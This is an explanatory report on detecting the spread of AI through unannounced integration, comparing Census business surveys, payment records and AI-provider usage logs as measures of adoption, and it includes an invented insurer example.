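# Detecting AI Capability Diffusion Through Unannounced Integration

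## What unannounced integration is and what traces it leaves

Capability diffusion is the spread of something AI can do from the companies that develop it into use by firms, governments and individuals. Some of that spread happens in public, as when a company launches a chatbot, newspapers write about it and people sign up. Much of it gets little outside notice. A software vendor may add an AI function to a program its customers already use, or a firm's engineers may download a model and run it on the firm's own servers. Unannounced integration means putting AI into a product, service or internal process without a public statement that identifies it. It need not involve secrecy, since the people responsible presumably often just see no reason to announce it.

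### Why launches and benchmarks miss it

Forecasters treat the speed of AI diffusion as a separate question from capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses how quickly AI would transform the economy if it reached general, human-level ability. Those who expect rapid change point to ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch, while those who expect slower change point to regulatory approval, liability and the time it takes to reorganise a company. To settle the question, both sides need to know how much AI is already in use, and where.

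The terms for this problem come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use *invention* for new AI methods, *innovation* for products that apply those methods, *adoption* for a person, team or firm deciding to use a product, and *diffusion* for the wider social process through which adoption rises. A product launch is part of innovation, and may come long before people use the product. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give a measure for each stage: benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies (which test whether a tool helps a professional do the job) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, when organisations adapt.

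Benchmark scores are therefore the wrong measure of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, a result with little bearing on whether it could practise law. Even a perfect score would not show how many law firms use the model.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's usage data to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. It found sharp rises after big launches, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025. But the measure counts only people who actively use a tool, so it misses a model that summarises support calls on a company's server.

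Press releases can understate or overstate a company's use of AI. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) suspects that company representatives were reluctant to admit to using AI when chatbots were new, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it. Allen is writing about survey answers, but the same pressure probably affects press releases too.

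Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. Part of their evidence is that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. This is fair evidence about chatbots but weaker evidence about unannounced integration, because people can only report the use they notice, and a model that runs in the background doesn't add to the hours they spend using AI.

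### Five routes

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should describe AI use by application rather than by firm. A firm may have many AI applications at once, some bought and some built. The five routes below likewise apply to individual applications, and one large company may use several of them at the same time.

The least visible form of unannounced integration is the *embedded feature*, an AI function that a vendor adds and switches on in software the customer already uses. The customer's IT administrator will know about it if they read the release notes, but the people who use the software all day may not. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, lists this among the main difficulties of measuring AI, since workers who don't realise they are using AI will say in surveys that they don't use it. Brookings' *Counting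 AI* points out that generative AI often arrives inside existing products at an unchanged price, so there is no new spending for accounts departments or statisticians to find.

Another firm's product may also use an *API*, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another company's AI model. A travel site's help chat can work this way. The site's engineers know that it does. The AI company has a customer account and a count of requests, but may not know who is using the chat, and the traveller may not know that an AI model is involved. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) used Anthropic's own records of such traffic to study how businesses use its models. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China gives examples of people encountering AI without knowing it, including a pharmacy's text about a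 prescription and a bank's text about an unusual purchase. Software from twenty years ago could have handled some of those messages, so the list probably overstates AI's role, but the recipient can't tell which messages involved AI.

Even the developer of an *open-weight model* may not know who is using it, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on machines they own or rent without sending requests back to the developer. The two committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track, because a firm can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which summarises roughly 250,000 support cases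 and calls a day. The food-delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions routine uses such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The firm's engineers know which model they are using, and whoever rents out the servers can tell that something is running on them. Customers may not know, as was the case for users of the coding tool Cursor's Composer 2 before an independent developer identified the Chinese model underneath.

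Firms also make *custom internal tools* for their own staff. Castellacci describes how KPMG, in 2025, took an assistant that SAP sells alongside its business software and applied it to about two hundred thousand pages of KPMG's own records of past system migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant, so the case falls between a purchase and an invention. Outsiders couldn't have identified this use from the invoice, which would be the same for a firm that bought the assistant and never opened it. They know about KPMG's tool because the World Economic Forum published the case. Without such publicity, a tool may be known only to the firm's own staff, and management might not know about it either. Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a fair amount of AI use without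 the knowledge or approval of bosses or IT departments, though Allen doubts that this still explains much of the disagreement between surveys.

The fifth route is *use inside an AI company before release*. The company uses a new model for its own tasks, which may include developing the next model, before offering it to anyone else. Its staff know, as does anyone the company chooses to brief. There is no outside vendor or customer, and no invoice for the model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal suggests that this use is hard to discover from outside. We count it as diffusion because the developer is itself a firm using the capability in its work, though one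 could object that the capability hasn't yet left its developer.

### The sequence of traces

In a tidy case, the traces of an integration appear in order. The firm budgets for an AI system, buys it, and hires people who can work with it. Engineers connect it to the firm's other systems, people use it, and it produces output. Eventually the firm discloses what it has done.

Tender documents can name the model to be integrated. IANS reports that the House committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required the integration of DeepSeek. Job advertisements are less specific. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) counts those that mention generative AI in a collection of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States, because use inside firms is so hard to observe. Such an advertisement gives a date by which a firm either planned to use generative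 AI or was already using it, but the reader can't always tell which.

The technical connection is a physical event in which a program starts sending data to a new address or a very large file of model weights is copied to a server. Hardly any outsiders can observe this. The committees' chairmen want to change that with an "AI bill of materials", which would let buyers identify the models behind a product.

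Logs accumulate once people use the system. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that firms' existing systems already hold evidence of use, such as usage exports from software platforms and the records engineers keep to trace what a program did. But the paper adds that the most detailed logs exist where an organisation has built AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, rather than merely handed out accounts. The depth of integration is therefore best measured where the integration was already hardest to overlook.

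Output is whatever the AI writes or decides, and outsiders can examine it only if it leaves the firm. Disclosure is the last trace to appear, and it may never appear. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration. Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". That may well be true, but a website notice wouldn't settle it, because it would show that a company uses a Chinese model without showing how much.

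The order matters because early traces give more warning but are weaker evidence of use. A budget line or a job advertisement can appear months before anyone uses the system, and the project may never lead to any use. A log or a disclosure is much better evidence of actual use, but by then the integration has already happened. Many integrations also skip steps. For example, an embedded feature can begin at the technical connection, without any earlier purchase or hiring.

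### The insurer

Unannounced integration can leave few public traces. In an invented example, an insurer with 600 claims handlers has licensed the same claims software for nine years. One night in March, the vendor installs a routine update, and from the next morning each claim file opens with a short summary of its correspondence. The vendor has no AI model of its own, so its servers send the file's text to an AI company's API, which returns the summary. The licence fee stays the same. The update notes, which only customers can open, contain a line about "smart summaries".

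| Trace | At the insurer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and purchase | None | The vendor pays the AI company, in the vendor's own name |
| Hiring | None; handlers need no new skill | Possibly one advertisement by the vendor for an engineer, months earlier |
| Technical connection | None that is new; data goes to the vendor's servers, as before | The vendor's servers start sending text to the API |
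| Use | At most a counter on an administrator's screen | Request logs at the vendor, by customer, and at the AI company, under the vendor's name |
| Output | Summaries in files that outsiders never read; a phrase may slip into a letter to a policyholder | Copies may remain on the vendor's servers |
| Disclosure | None | One line in the update notes |

Suppose an insurer that uses AI to process claims is in the sample for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), through which the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI use every two weeks. The form goes to someone in the finance department, whose honest answer is "no" or "do not know". About a tenth of respondents chose "do not know" in the last surveys of 2025, by Allen's count. Brookings proposes that national accounts should treat an insurer's claims-processing AI as they treat legal or IT services, and that statisticians should collect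 spending data "where they exist" and estimate the rest. This insurer has no separate AI spending to report, so statisticians would have to estimate it.

The vendor, on the other hand, could answer for all its customers at once. If two hundred insurers run the same software, all of them got AI summaries that night, and a chart of adoption by firm would show a sudden jump where a forecaster expects a gradual rise. It is less clear whether they adopted AI that night, since nobody at the insurers decided to, and a panel that handlers scroll past isn't in use. The sensible adoption date is the first day a handler relies on a summary, and only the handler is likely to know when that was.

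### Terms for judging a source

Coverage and lag are useful terms for comparing sources that fail in different ways. *Coverage* is the share of real integrations that a source can register. A record of payments to model developers, for example, does not cover Airbnb's Qwen models, since Airbnb pays their developer nothing. *Lag* is the time between an integration and its appearance in a published source. The Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey covered AI use from 2020 to 2022 and came out in autumn 2024, Goldschlag notes, whereas BTOS results describe a period less than a month old.

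A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for use that nobody can observe. Job advertisements, for example, are a proxy for AI use at work. Most research on adoption relies on proxies or on asking people; *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) lists patents, company surveys and the skills in job advertisements as the usual sources. A *false positive* is a case that a source wrongly flags as AI use, for instance when a recruiter pastes a line about AI tools into an advertisement for a job that doesn't involve them.

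A *series break* is a change in wording, method or sample that makes earlier and later readings incomparable. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The reported share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent because the question had changed.

The last distinction is between *adoption*, whether an organisation uses AI at all, and *intensity*, how much it uses. Measures of adoption depend on whom one counts, which is largely why Allen's estimates for the United States in late 2025 run from 18 to 78 percent. Intensity is harder to measure, and Brookings notes that the Census Bureau did not design BTOS to measure it. The two can differ widely. In one survey that Allen uses, about 41 percent of workers had used generative AI at work by November 2025,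 but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on BTOS data from that winter, found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three business functions or fewer. The insurer adopted AI on a single morning in March, but the intensity of its use depends on how many of the 600 handlers have stopped reading the file underneath the summary.

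## Business surveys and payment records

A firm that never announces its use of AI may still report it to a statistical office or pay an AI company for it. In early autumn 2026, the main official survey of American businesses put AI use at about a quarter of firms, while the best-known record of payments put it at more than half. Both figures are probably sound, but they measure different things, and neither is likely to include an insurer whose claims software suddenly began writing summaries using AI.

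### How the Census Bureau counts firms

The official figure comes from BTOS. Every year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, mostly by email, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. The questions cover the previous two weeks and the coming six months, and replying is voluntary. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample includes employers of every size but excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, so BTOS does not measure government use of AI.

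Results come out fast. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Willison (2026) charted AI adoption using a release published on 22 October 2026. It covered the two weeks to 4 October, a lag of eighteen days.

A poster related to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of around 10 percent, or some 117,000 businesses, for the long AI questionnaire sent out in the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau tries to correct for nonresponse by giving extra weight to the kinds of business that reply less often, sorted by state, industry and size. But its top size class is "20 or more employees", which groups a workshop of 25 people with a national bank. If AI users in that class are more or less likely to reply than the other businesses in it, the weights won't correct the resulting bias. There is no strong reason to expect such a difference, since most of the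 questionnaire is about sales, hiring and prices, but nobody outside the Bureau can check.

Single readings also fluctuate. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled by a consultancy from Census data, shows the share of firms using AI falling from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two consecutive surveys in early 2026, then recovering to 18.2 percent. Consecutive surveys go to different panels of firms, which presumably explains part of the fluctuation. Comparing a reading with the one twelve weeks earlier is safer, because the Bureau contacted the same firms both times. On that comparison, the 17.5 percent reading was a slight rise from 17.3 percent.

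### The new question of November 2025

When the Census Bureau first asked businesses about AI, in September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The Bureau deliberately kept the original question narrow. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the question was about production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

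The broader question, which asks about AI use in any business function, took effect on 17 November 2025, and the first reading was 17.3 percent. A federal shutdown had stopped the survey for the previous six weeks, so the jump reflects a little real growth as well as the new wording. That growth can't be much, since Allen puts growth under the old question at 3.9 percentage points for the whole year to September 2025.

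The size of the jump depended on the industry. In professional services, which includes lawyers and accountants, reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 47 percent. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, because few manufacturers had said yes before. A factory that used AI only to write its sales emails could truthfully answer "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. No single multiplier will therefore join the two series, and a forecaster who needs a long trend has to treat them separately.

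The difference was larger still among firms with 250 or more employees. About 12 percent of them reported AI use in September 2025. Under the broader wording, the share was about 30 percent by February 2026 and 40.7 percent by early October, using Willison's average of six surveys. Willison had returned to the data because of a chart published in September 2025 by the investment firm Apollo Global Management. It appeared to show large companies retreating from AI, with the share using it falling from around 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Reported use among large firms has since risen steadily under the broader wording, so the dip would have been a poor basis for forecasting a decline in 2026.

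Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, had argued for nearly a year that the Census Bureau's old question on AI use was confusing and missed back-office uses. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian also mentions a Census economist who opposed new wording because it would break the trend from 2023 to 2025. Both arguments had merit. Asking half of each panel the old question for one twelve-week cycle would have met the economist's objection by giving a conversion rate for each industry.

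According to Kent Applied's table, the new series for all firms rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026.

### More questions for the same firms

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau added detailed AI questions for all six panels. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. When the same answers were weighted by each firm's number of employees, the figure was 32 percent. Adopters used AI chiefly in sales and marketing (52 percent of them), strategy (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production was among the least common uses, which helps explain why so few firms had reported using AI when asked about production.

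The supplement also covered employees' use of AI in their own tasks, which 23 percent of firms reported, or 41 percent weighted by employment. So at least one firm in twenty reported that its workers used AI but did not report that the firm did. Respondents at these firms evidently didn't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business.

That 41 percent is suspiciously low, since it only matches the share of workers in Allen's worker survey who said they used generative AI at work. The share of workers whose firm has at least one AI user should be much higher than the share who use AI themselves, because most AI users have colleagues who don't. The two surveys cover slightly different populations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the people answering for large firms either don't know about their colleagues' AI use or don't count it.

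### Executives and card payments

Senior executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI on average across the four countries. The American and British teams recruited executives by telephone to confirm that they held the jobs they claimed, and did not pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80 percent of respondents in research that the paper cites. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, so executives who report that their firm uses AI may be describing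 very little use.

Payment records can show which firms buy AI without a survey. Ramp supplies businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and each month it publishes the share of its customers that have adopted AI, based on a sample of more than 85,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product or service, which Ramp identifies from the merchant's name and the line items on receipts and bills. The share was 55.9 percent in September 2026 and 56.8 percent in October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported the October figure on 11 November.

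Ramp's data also show how much firms spend on AI, which the standard BTOS question can't. In September the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee. The median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $9,567.53. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. An adoption rate counts a company with a single chatbot subscription the same as one of the top spenders.

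Early spending figures, however, may be revised. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1 percent fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, and offered several explanations, including summer holidays and lower prices. He warned that late transactions could change the numbers. They seem to have done so, because Ramp's index page later gave the August figure as $8,568, which is higher than the July figure first reported. The July figure may also have been revised upward by then. Adoption rates barely changed between the two publications, with Anthropic's August share revised from 43.8 to 43.5 percent, so they are safer to use early.

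Ramp's adoption series also has a break, because the company changed how it tracks AI purchases across vendors in June 2026. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced a shift in focus from adoption to intensity on the grounds that the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". That description fits poorly with Ramp's index, which stood at 50.4 percent in March and has recently gained about a point a month or less, a pace at which it would take more than three years to reach 100 percent.

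### Accounting for the gaps

| Source | Reading | What it counts | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, standard question | 24.6%, early October 2026 | Firms reporting AI in any business function | Two weeks |
| BTOS during the supplement | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | The same | Two weeks |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69%, winter 2025–26 | Firms whose executives report current use, in four countries | None stated; "currently" |
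| Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI | One month |

Measured adoption depends heavily on whether a survey counts firms or workers. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ 27 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent. A count of firms is therefore mostly a count of small firms. Suppose one company with a thousand workers uses AI and nine companies with ten workers each don't. Ten percent of the firms have adopted AI, but the one that has employs 92 percent of the workers.

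The Census economists calculated AI use from the same answers with and without weighting by employment, and weighting raised the figure from 18 to 32 percent. The figure for the American part of the executive survey, also weighted by employment, was 78 percent in the same season. Weighting therefore explains 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent, leaving 46 for other differences between the surveys. Also counting employees' own use raises the Census figure to 41 percent and reduces the remaining gap to 37 points.

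Some of the remaining gap must come from who answers the survey. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know best what their firm does, but Allen suspects there is pressure to report AI use, which may push executives' answers up. The definition of AI use also matters. The executives' most common answers were named uses, such as text generation and visual content creation, and naming a use probably helps people remember it better than a general question about "business functions" does. The wording probably explains more of the gap than the respondent's seniority does, though none of these surveys tests this.

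Ramp's figure differs from the Census figure mainly because the two use different samples and definitions. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses. Firm size doesn't explain the gap, since half of Ramp's small customers pay for AI, while the BTOS rate is between 21 and 24 percent for every size class below 20 employees. Industry mix doesn't explain it by itself either, since 42.5 percent of Ramp's healthcare customers paid for AI in September, while 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses in BTOS reported using it. The remaining explanation is some combination of unusually keen Ramp customers and BTOS respondents who forget a subscription. Asking Ramp's customers the Census question would separate the two. Until someone does, it is a mistake to describe Ramp's figure as a share of all businesses,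 as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) does in its opening summary.

Survey samples can be heavily skewed towards large organisations. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

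The time window probably matters least. In the worker survey, 40.7 percent had used generative AI at work at all and 35.2 percent had used it in the previous week, so a one-week window misses about one user in seven. At the other extreme, JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* permanently counts a business as an adopter once it has paid for an AI service, even if it cancels a month later. That series can't fall, so it can't show whether firms are giving up on AI.

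### What wording alone can do

European statisticians ask about AI differently, so their figures give a rough test of how wording affects survey results. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares BTOS with the survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates across 32 countries. The European form lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose, and what that purpose is. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production.

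The economists applied this relationship to the United States. About 7 percent of American firms reported AI in production in early 2025, which implied that 34 percent used it for something. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, 17 percent of firms reported using AI. The prediction error was larger than these figures suggest, because the share answering yes to the old question had risen to 10 percent by October, and the European pattern would then have predicted 45.4 percent.

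The new wording multiplied the American figure by about 1.7, not by four or five. The economists think that a list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses that a general question misses, and they note that the more detailed Census supplements also found higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the Europeans do, made little difference. The list is a better explanation than the possibility that many Americans had read the old question broadly and were already counting their uses in marketing. In the Bureau's own interviews, some respondents took the wording so literally that they thought it didn't apply to them. The effect of the list implies that even the new BTOS question identifies far fewer firms than a European form would.

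### A forecast that came due

BTOS also asks whether businesses expect to use AI during the next six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the answers from the winter of 2025–26 pointed to 22 percent of businesses using it. The six months ended between mid-May and early August 2026, depending on when each panel answered. In Kent Applied's table, the seven readings for that period start at 20.6 percent, end at 22.4 and average 21.3. The first reading above 22 was for the two weeks to 9 August.

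This is a good result for a forecast based only on firms' own plans. It wasn't chance, since Allen found that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. If anything, firms slightly exceeded their plans, because a business that used AI once in the spring has fulfilled a plan to use it "during the next six months" but will answer "no" when asked about a particular fortnight in July.

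The poster for the same paper dates the 22 percent forecast to "Fall 2026". If so, it was too low, because the September and early October readings were 23.8 to 24.6 percent. Later expectations were also too low, as the share of firms expecting to use AI never exceeded 23 percent between December and May, according to the Census Bureau. The Bureau switched to its new yearly sample in late July, but the readings before and after the switch were 21.5 and 21.8 percent, so the new sample doesn't seem to have caused the faster growth.

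The expectations question gives up to six months' notice of planned adoption. It can't give notice of embedded features, because firms don't plan for updates their vendors haven't mentioned. Such unplanned adoption is one possible reason AI use exceeded expectations in the autumn, though the survey results would look the same if firms had suddenly changed their minds about AI.

### Features that nobody buys

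The Census Bureau has partly tested whether respondents count embedded features. It says it held two rounds of test interviews before the supplement, the last of which ended on 20 June 2025. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) had interviewers take people through the draft question by question, asking what "Artificial Intelligence" meant to them, which records they would look at and whether a colleague would have been better to ask.

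According to Bureau findings quoted by Kharazian, some respondents first said their business did not use AI, but turned out in conversation to be using it for hiring, accounting or project management, or through "AI tools provided as part of software workflows". The broader wording should help identify uses such as hiring and accounting. It should help less with embedded tools, because an emailed form has no interviewer to ask follow-up questions.

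Even a skilled interviewer can't get respondents to report a feature they have never noticed, so the tests reveal only the less serious part of the problem. None of the draft questionnaire's seventeen questions asked whether AI had been added to software the business already had. The nearest options were that the business had bought specialised software or used a vendor to install AI, and the insurer had never decided to do either.

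Payment records also miss this feature because Ramp looks for the names of AI products on bills, and the insurer's bill names only the claims software. If every firm in the example were a Ramp customer, the index would show the vendor as the only adopter and the two hundred insurers as not using AI. In Ramp's actual data for December 2025, only 4.3 percent of businesses paid Google for AI. Kharazian warned that this was likely an undercount because many firms get the Gemini model at no extra charge with Google's office software. JPMorganChase also leaves embedded features out of its measure.

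Open-weight models are nearly as hard to find in payment records. Kharazian estimated that 3.6 percent of Ramp businesses used them in August 2026, based on payments to platforms that pass requests on to many different models. Those platforms also sell access to closed models, so Kharazian thinks the true figure is lower. But firms that run downloaded models on their own servers don't pay these platforms for them, so the estimate misses that use and could be too low.

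Payment records can still reveal some unannounced integration, especially when a firm buys a model to put behind its own service. In October 2026 customer-support departments accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian thinks that firms may be putting models behind their customer-service chats. Few of those firms will have issued a press release, and many of their customers won't know, but the change was visible within weeks of the payments. The AI companies' own usage records should show the same shift.

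### "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The legal meaning is unchanged because the order gives the new term the statutory definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But "superintelligence" ordinarily means a machine that surpasses the best human minds, so a shop owner who uses an automatic transcription tool might reasonably deny having one.

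Since 19 October, the Census Bureau's form has asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of its functions, with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison, who found the new wording in a data file, hoped the note would prevent confusion. The Bureau also replaced its examples, which may well matter more than the change of name. The old examples were mostly technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones are jobs that a business might recognise, such as marketing, coding, forecasting and pricing.

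The first two readings under the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, after 24.6 under the old. The fairer comparison is again with twelve weeks earlier, when the Bureau surveyed the same panels and still used the term AI. The share rose by 2.4 points in one panel and 2.6 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 points over the previous twelve weeks. There is no sign that the new name put people off, but "Super Intelligence" may have deterred some respondents from answering yes while the clearer examples persuaded a similar number of others to do so. The published figures can't separate these effects because the Bureau changed the name and the examples at the same time.

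Reported use did fall among businesses in one industry, health and social care, from 27.6 to 24.6 percent with the first SI survey, and it recovered only to 25.3 percent in the next. The same series had fallen by three points in February 2026, when the wording hadn't changed, and had recovered within two weeks, so this drop may also be noise.

The order also affects searches of federal documents for mentions of AI. Agencies have followed it unevenly, and Giella found both terms side by side on government websites. One Energy Department announcement promotes "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve Office of Science projects it lists have "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A count of documents that mention AI will therefore fall after September 2026 unless the search includes both terms.

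## Usage records held by AI providers

A company that runs an AI model for its customers, as Anthropic does with Claude, gets a record of every request, whether or not the customer has told anyone that it uses AI. Outsiders can't yet check these records for a jump matching the one Ramp found in customer-support spending. The logs are private, and in November the public dashboard of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports Anthropic compiles from its logs, was still dated 26 June 2026.

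### How logs become statistics

The contents of a log depend on the product. OpenAI has weekly counts of messages, active users and output tokens for each customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and administer centrally. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, could also link many of the users to job titles. An API log holds the text a customer's program sent, the text the model returned and the number of tokens to charge for.

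Anthropic publishes counts instead of its customers' text. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the Index to cover the API, uses a random sample of one million transcripts from August 2025. The sample came from customers who accounted for roughly half of the API use that Anthropic sells directly. Each transcript was one prompt and one response, so a long exchange could appear as a fragment from its middle.

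A Claude model then matched each transcript to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. It also judged whether the transcript showed *automation*, in which the user hands over a task and perhaps comments on the result, or *augmentation*, in which the user works through a task with the model, asks for an explanation or has it check finished work. Separately, the researchers grouped transcripts by subject without using a fixed list of subjects. They left out small groups to protect privacy. For the Claude.ai chatbot, a subject group needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts to be included.

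Sampling error is small with a million transcripts. The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.05 percentage points for a share of 44 percent when *n* is one million. The true error is somewhat larger, because one customer can supply thousands of near-identical transcripts. The choice of classifier affects the result far more. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to classify the same August conversations from Claude.ai, the automated share was 45 percent instead of 49.

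Anthropic changed the classifier again for the next edition, and the automated share on Claude.ai fell by four percentage points. Anthropic considers such classifier effects modest, and users may well have changed their habits that autumn. But switching classifiers had already changed the share by at least that much on identical data.

### Requests from programs

Among these records, API traffic is the closest to unannounced integration. Someone who opens a chatbot knows what they are using, but a program can pass an API response straight to its users or into another system, as happens with the insurer's claim summaries. In August 2025, 77 percent of API transcripts showed automation and 12 percent showed augmentation, while the two were nearly even on Claude.ai. Automation was more common than augmentation for 97 percent of the tasks in the API data, compared with 47 percent on Claude.ai.

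Automated requests are not necessarily unannounced, since some firms advertise their AI services and much API traffic comes from programmers who chose the tool themselves. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations, mostly coding, accounted for 44 percent of transcripts.

The smaller categories are more informative here. Office and administrative tasks made up about 10 percent. In the grouping by subject, marketing and other professional writing made up 4.7 percent, and processing business and recruitment data made up 1.9 percent. Job applicants whose CVs are processed this way may well not know it.

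The length of a request gives a clue to how deeply a firm has connected the model to its own data. Across tasks, Appel and colleagues found that a 1 percent longer input went with a 0.38 percent longer output. At that rate, a task with twice the output has about six times the input. They suspect that scattered company information holds back complex uses more than the model's abilities do. Price seemed to matter less, because by their preliminary estimate a task that cost 10 percent less would see only about 3 percent more use. If a customer's inputs suddenly grow from a paragraph to forty pages, the customer has probably connected the model to a document store or database, and the provider could notice this long before anyone announced it.

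### August 2025 to February 2026

| Data from | Published | Automated share of API transcripts | Computer and mathematical tasks | Ten most common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 77% | 44% | 28% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Still the larger share | 46% | 32% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | "Decreased sharply" | Higher again | 33% |

Coding's share of API traffic grew while its share of chatbot conversations shrank. According to the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40 percent of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34 percent in November 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic said that coding was moving from the chatbot to the API, where Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had come to make up a large share of the sampled traffic. A forecaster who watched only the chatbot might have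 concluded that AI coding was declining.

According to the March report, these tasks had grown by 14 percent in the API since August. Applying that growth to the earlier 44 percent share gives about half, but the result might not be comparable with the earlier figures because Anthropic had also moved to a newer edition of the occupational codes.

Office tasks rose by about three percentage points between August and November, to 13 percent of API transcripts. The subject groups that Anthropic lists include office work that hardly any firm would announce: writing personalised sales emails to other businesses (0.47 percent of all transcripts), drafting replies to business correspondence (0.28 percent), building and running invoice systems (0.24 percent), sorting emails into categories (0.23 percent), and arranging meetings and appointments (0.16 percent).

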